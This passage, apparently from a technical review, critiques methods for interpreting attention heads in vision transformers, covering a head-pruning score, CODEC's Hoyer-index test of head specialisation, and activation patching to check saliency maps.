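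This doesn't explain why the ratio falls from around 0.4 to 0.07. The algorithm fits its masks to the unmodified model, so one would expect BIG to be low before any heads are removed. Cutting the soft mask to 35% of the pixels may remove some that the original model needed. Reporting BIG before and after that cut would help explain the high starting values.

Another weakness of the head score is that it ignores FIG. If removing a head made the model give the same probabilities for every image, removing the background would no longer change them. BIG would fall to zero and the head would get the highest possible score, even though it had been essential for recognising objects. A safer score would also require FIG to stay high.

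The accuracy gains are hard to reconcile with other results in the same work. When Maliha and Hougen removed only the early, middle or late heads among the 16, accuracy fell by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively, and the ratio fell by 0.068 in total. Removing all 16 supposedly raises accuracy by an average of 18.6 points and lowers the ratio by about 0.35. Redundancy could make the effect of removing all 16 larger than the three separate effects combined, but it doesn't readily explain why three small losses in accuracy would become a large gain.

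Another test varied the number of heads removed from InternVL2-26B, using a random 80% of Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 79.6% with no heads removed to 82.1% with 16 removed, a gain of 2.5 points compared with 22.4 in the main result. Leaving out 20% of the images cannot explain the difference, because accuracy on those images would have to exceed 100% to bring the total to the main result's 90.4%. The two experiments must therefore differ in some other way, and it is safer to expect the smaller gain.

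The results on Waterbirds are better evidence that the heads carried background information, because accuracy there doesn't depend on the masks. Removing the 16 heads raised InternVL2-26B's accuracy on the worst group from 68.9% to 86.2%. Another pruning method reached 71.1%, but the comparison doesn't include removing random heads. That control would be valuable, because random removal raised one CLIP model's score by 10 points on the same kind of test.

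### CODEC: are heads specialised at all?

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about heads. Their method, CODEC, estimates how much each hidden unit contributes to a network's output, then looks for groups of units that act together. The researchers applied it to ViT-B, which has 12 heads in each attention layer. Each head outputs 64 numbers, called channels.

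They estimated every channel's contribution to the predicted class by averaging gradients over ten steps, and added up the results over all tokens. They then added up the channels in each head and measured how unevenly the 12 totals were distributed with the Hoyer index:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

Here *x* holds the *n* = 12 totals, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if only one head contributes.

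For comparison, the researchers divided the same channels at random into 12 groups. Real heads scored slightly higher than the random groups, but the difference was well within the variation from image to image. Scores for individual channels were much more uneven. Melander and colleagues concluded that heads are "minimally specialized" and that the important channels are spread across many heads.

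The difference is small compared with the variation between images, but it may not be due to chance if it recurs on most of them. Comparing the real and random groups image by image would test this.

More importantly, the index doesn't measure whether heads attend to different regions. If six heads each contribute 1 from the object and the other six each contribute 1 from the background, the 12 totals are equal and the index is 0, even though the two groups use entirely different regions. Summing each head's contributions over all tokens discards their location before the index is calculated. It also lets a head's positive contribution from the object cancel a negative one from the background.

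A head can specialise spatially even when functions are spread over its channels. All 64 channels of a head share one set of attention weights, so they read from the same patches, but each channel can carry different information from them. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) makes a related point about another version of CLIP, where each head has to encode several concepts because there are far fewer heads than concepts.

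The CODEC result conflicts with the stronger claim that a few heads produce most of each prediction. It is also hard to reconcile with *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention* (2025), which reports that each head in a classifier focuses on a subset of the labels. Such heads should contribute unevenly to the prediction for any one image, unless they focus only weakly on their labels. Different models and measures could also explain the disagreement.

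A direct test would keep the tokens separate and measure, for each head, the balance between the total contributions from object patches and from background patches. The same balance could be measured for random groups of 64 channels. If it varied more between real heads than between random groups, the heads' spatial specialisation would extend to their effect on the prediction.

Removing all the heads in one layer of ViT-B reduced performance by only about 10%, because the skip connections carry information from earlier layers past the removed heads. Removing just one of the 12 heads will often change accuracy too little to detect, so the class score is a more sensitive measure.

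### Checking the final map by activation patching

Once someone has combined the heads into a final map, it is possible to test whether its bright patches matter. Izadi and colleagues do this by activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a network into another. For each patch, their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the photograph and on a blank image, and store the activations from both.
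2. Start with the blank image's activations, and replace those of the chosen patch and its immediate neighbours with the photograph's. Do this from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network, which is layer 16 in a 24-layer model.
3. Let [CLS] gather information from this mixture and continue to the output.
4. Use the resulting score for the class as the patch's importance.

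Giving each patch its own copy of the [CLS] token makes it possible to test every patch in one pass. In tests on four large vision transformers, maps made this way had the best deletion scores on all four, and their insertion scores were the best or close to it.

Patching can find evidence that deletion misses. If a dog's face and its body are each enough for the answer "dog", deleting either changes little, but copying either into the blank image should raise the score. When two image patches matter only together, copying in just one may do nothing, but deleting either should lower the score, so using both tests guards against both mistakes.

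To check a saliency map, one can compare the patching scores of its brightest patches with those of the same number of random patches. Higher scores for the brightest patches show that the map marks useful parts of the image. They don't show that the heads behind the map matter, because a map made from a head that attends to the object would pass the same test even if that head had no effect on the output.

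One way to test a head is to copy its output between two matched images, such as the same bird on land and on water. If copying the output from the water version into the land version raises the score for "waterbird", the head carries background information that affects the prediction. Because the copied output comes from a real image, this method avoids some of the unnatural states that can arise from replacing the output with zeros or an average.

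Outlier patches can still mislead the patch test, because their tokens hold information about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model, these outliers appear well before the two-thirds point, so copying the token of an empty patch of sky could raise the score for "aircraft". The increase would reflect information stored in the token rather than anything visible in that patch. Plotting the token norms beside the patching scores helps catch these cases.

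Another approach is to build a model that makes its prediction using only the regions its map marks. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a two-stage model. The first stage processes the whole image and selects the relevant regions, and the second makes the prediction with attention limited to those regions. The background can't enter the second stage directly, but it can still influence which regions the first stage selects.
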